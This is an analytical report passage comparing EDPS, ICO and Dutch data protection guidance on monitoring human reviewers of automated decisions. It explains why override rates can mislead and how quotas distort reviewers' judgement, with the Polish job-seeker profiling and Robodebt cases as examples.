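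Where operators supervise a system and have the authority to intervene, the institution should also record and analyse every override, measure operators' average reaction time, and audit a sample of decision logs, for example 10%, that includes different kinds of outcome. It should regularly plant anomalies, where it can do so without affecting anyone, and record how accurately and quickly operators respond.

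None of this is binding. The EDPS offers the checklist to EU institutions for self-assessment and states that it was not designed as a formal test of compliance. An institution's answers therefore do not settle whether it complies with the law.

In *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to log when a reviewer overrides an AI decision and why, and to give reviewers a manageable caseload. It also suggests mystery shopping as an option, in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful. The toolkit still cites the old Article 22.

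The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published the final version of its guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the guidance calls for continuous monitoring with metrics that include override rates. The March draft described a count of rejected outcomes as only "a starting point for further investigation". It also recommended regular mystery shopping to test whether reviewers notice and reject misleading data or outputs. Its other recommendations were to make some decisions entirely without the algorithm and to track complaints and objections from the people affected.

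### What the indicators measure

| What it measures | EDPS checklist | ICO toolkit | Dutch draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following or overriding | Override frequency, with a record of every override | Log of overrides with reasons | How often reviewers reject the outcome |
| Speed | Average reaction time, and speed when anomalies appear | None | Usual time per case and cases per day |
| Checking | Grounds for each decision | Considerations behind each decision | Whether reviewers can justify accepting or rejecting an outcome |
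| Detection | Error detection rate, and accuracy when anomalies appear | Mystery shopping (optional) | Mystery shopping |

Speed can be good or bad depending on the task. The EDPS lists average reaction time under interface design, where shorter is better because an operator may have to stop a system quickly. When someone reviews a benefits claim, a short time could mean they did not read the file. The Dutch draft says that less time makes a review less meaningful, but that the right amount depends on the context.

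The checking row is the weakest because neither the EDPS nor the ICO suggests recording whether reviewers opened the evidence. A written justification is a poor substitute, since a reviewer can accept an output first and think of reasons afterwards, or take them from the system, as most analysts did in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial.

A sampled decision log's place in the table depends on how the auditor uses it. If the auditor only counts overrides, the sample measures the same thing as the full override log. To measure error detection, someone has to establish the correct answer for every sampled case, and even then a 10% sample of an accurate system's decisions may contain hardly any errors.

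The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), an earlier report that the checklist draws on, recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. This should find more errors, but the organisation has to weight the results, or it will overestimate how often the system is wrong. The report also points out that audits of past decisions can come too late to prevent harm and may miss errors that affect people outside the sample.

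The tests of people working without the system do not fit any row, because they measure the reviewers' own skill. A reviewer who cannot make a decision alone may struggle to recognise when the system gets it wrong, but doing well on these tests does not show that a reviewer stays alert when the system's answer is on the screen. If the organisation also runs the system on the test cases and hides its output from the reviewers, it can calculate the match rate, the share of cases in which reviewer and system independently agree.

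The Dutch draft also suggests adding randomly chosen people to those an algorithm has selected for further review. Reviewers then can't assume that everyone they see is suspicious. The random cases can also reveal errors that no override log contains, such as a fraudulent claim that the algorithm failed to flag.

An error detection rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate, but the EDPS does not list false alarms as a separate indicator. An institution could include them in the accuracy it records during exercises with planted anomalies, if it also counts the correct outputs that operators reject.

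### What an override rate can mean

The EDPS report cites VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS comments that such high agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but that it also raises doubts about whether the officers were judging for themselves. The officers may also have examined each case and agreed with an accurate assessment.

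Very different situations can produce the same override rate, whether it is low or high:

| System's error rate | Errors the reviewer rejects | Correct outputs the reviewer rejects | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | All | None | 2% |
| 20% | One in ten | None | 2% |
| 20% | All | None | 20% |
| 2% | All | About 18% | 20% |

A regulator who saw only an override rate of 2% could not tell an excellent system with a careful reviewer from a poor system with an inattentive one.

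A high override rate is also hard to interpret. The EDPS checklist treats a need for frequent human intervention to make a system work correctly or avoid harm as a sign that the system is deficient, and advises against using it until its developers have dealt with the risks. This description fits the third row of the table, but in the fourth row the system is as accurate as in the first, and nearly all the overrides are mistakes.

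An organisation could worry that a very low override rate will make its human review look token, and that a very high one will make the product look defective. It would then have a reason to prefer a rate in between, regardless of how many errors its reviewers catch.

Overrides can also make decisions less fair. The EDPS report describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A bank's override log could therefore look like evidence of independent judgement even if some overrides were discriminatory.

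### When the rate becomes a target

Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 cases and the AI is wrong in 10 of them. The reviewer rejects 8 of the errors and 12 correct outputs, an override rate of 2%. A manager thinks this is too low and sets a quota of 5%, so the reviewer must reject 30 more outputs. Only two errors remain, so at least 28 of the extra overrides will be mistakes. A reviewer who chose the 30 at random from the accepted cases would probably find neither error.

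A conscientious reviewer might meet the quota by objecting to more doubtful cases. In signal detection terms, this lowers the threshold for objecting without improving sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. Others might look for easy overrides, such as raising a risk score from 6 to 7 or rejecting outputs when nobody is likely to complain, or might meet the quota early in the month and accept everything afterwards. An insurer's reviewers could meet it entirely by refusing claims that the system would have approved. A log of reasons might not expose any of this, since doctors who override drug alerts often give uninformative stock reasons.

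Under a maximum override rate, reviewers close to the limit might accept an output they believed to be wrong, and the organisation would record an improvement.

Two cases from public administration show how staff can respond to what their superiors monitor or reward, though neither involved an override quota. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the category. But according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft, they learned from a handbook that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned staff against correcting profiles "because the Ministry will check it". The advisers rarely overrode the algorithm because they feared punishment for mistakes.

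The EDPS report adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Heavy workloads and poor training also made it harder for advisers to intervene, so monitoring was probably not the only reason for the low override rate. A ministry that looked only at the log could have concluded the algorithm was almost always right.

The other case is Robodebt, an Australian system that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review. The EDPS report attributes this partly to internal policies and performance targets that prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

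The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens's draft acknowledges that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to challenge an algorithm openly, and suggests that organisations can prevent this through the way they carry out and explain the monitoring. The EDPS recommends looking for the causes of a failure in the whole system instead of blaming the operator. An organisation could, for example, publish override rates only for whole teams and use each reviewer's results on planted errors for training. Reviewers would then have less reason to change their decisions to affect the override rate, although a team under pressure could still agree informally on how often to object.
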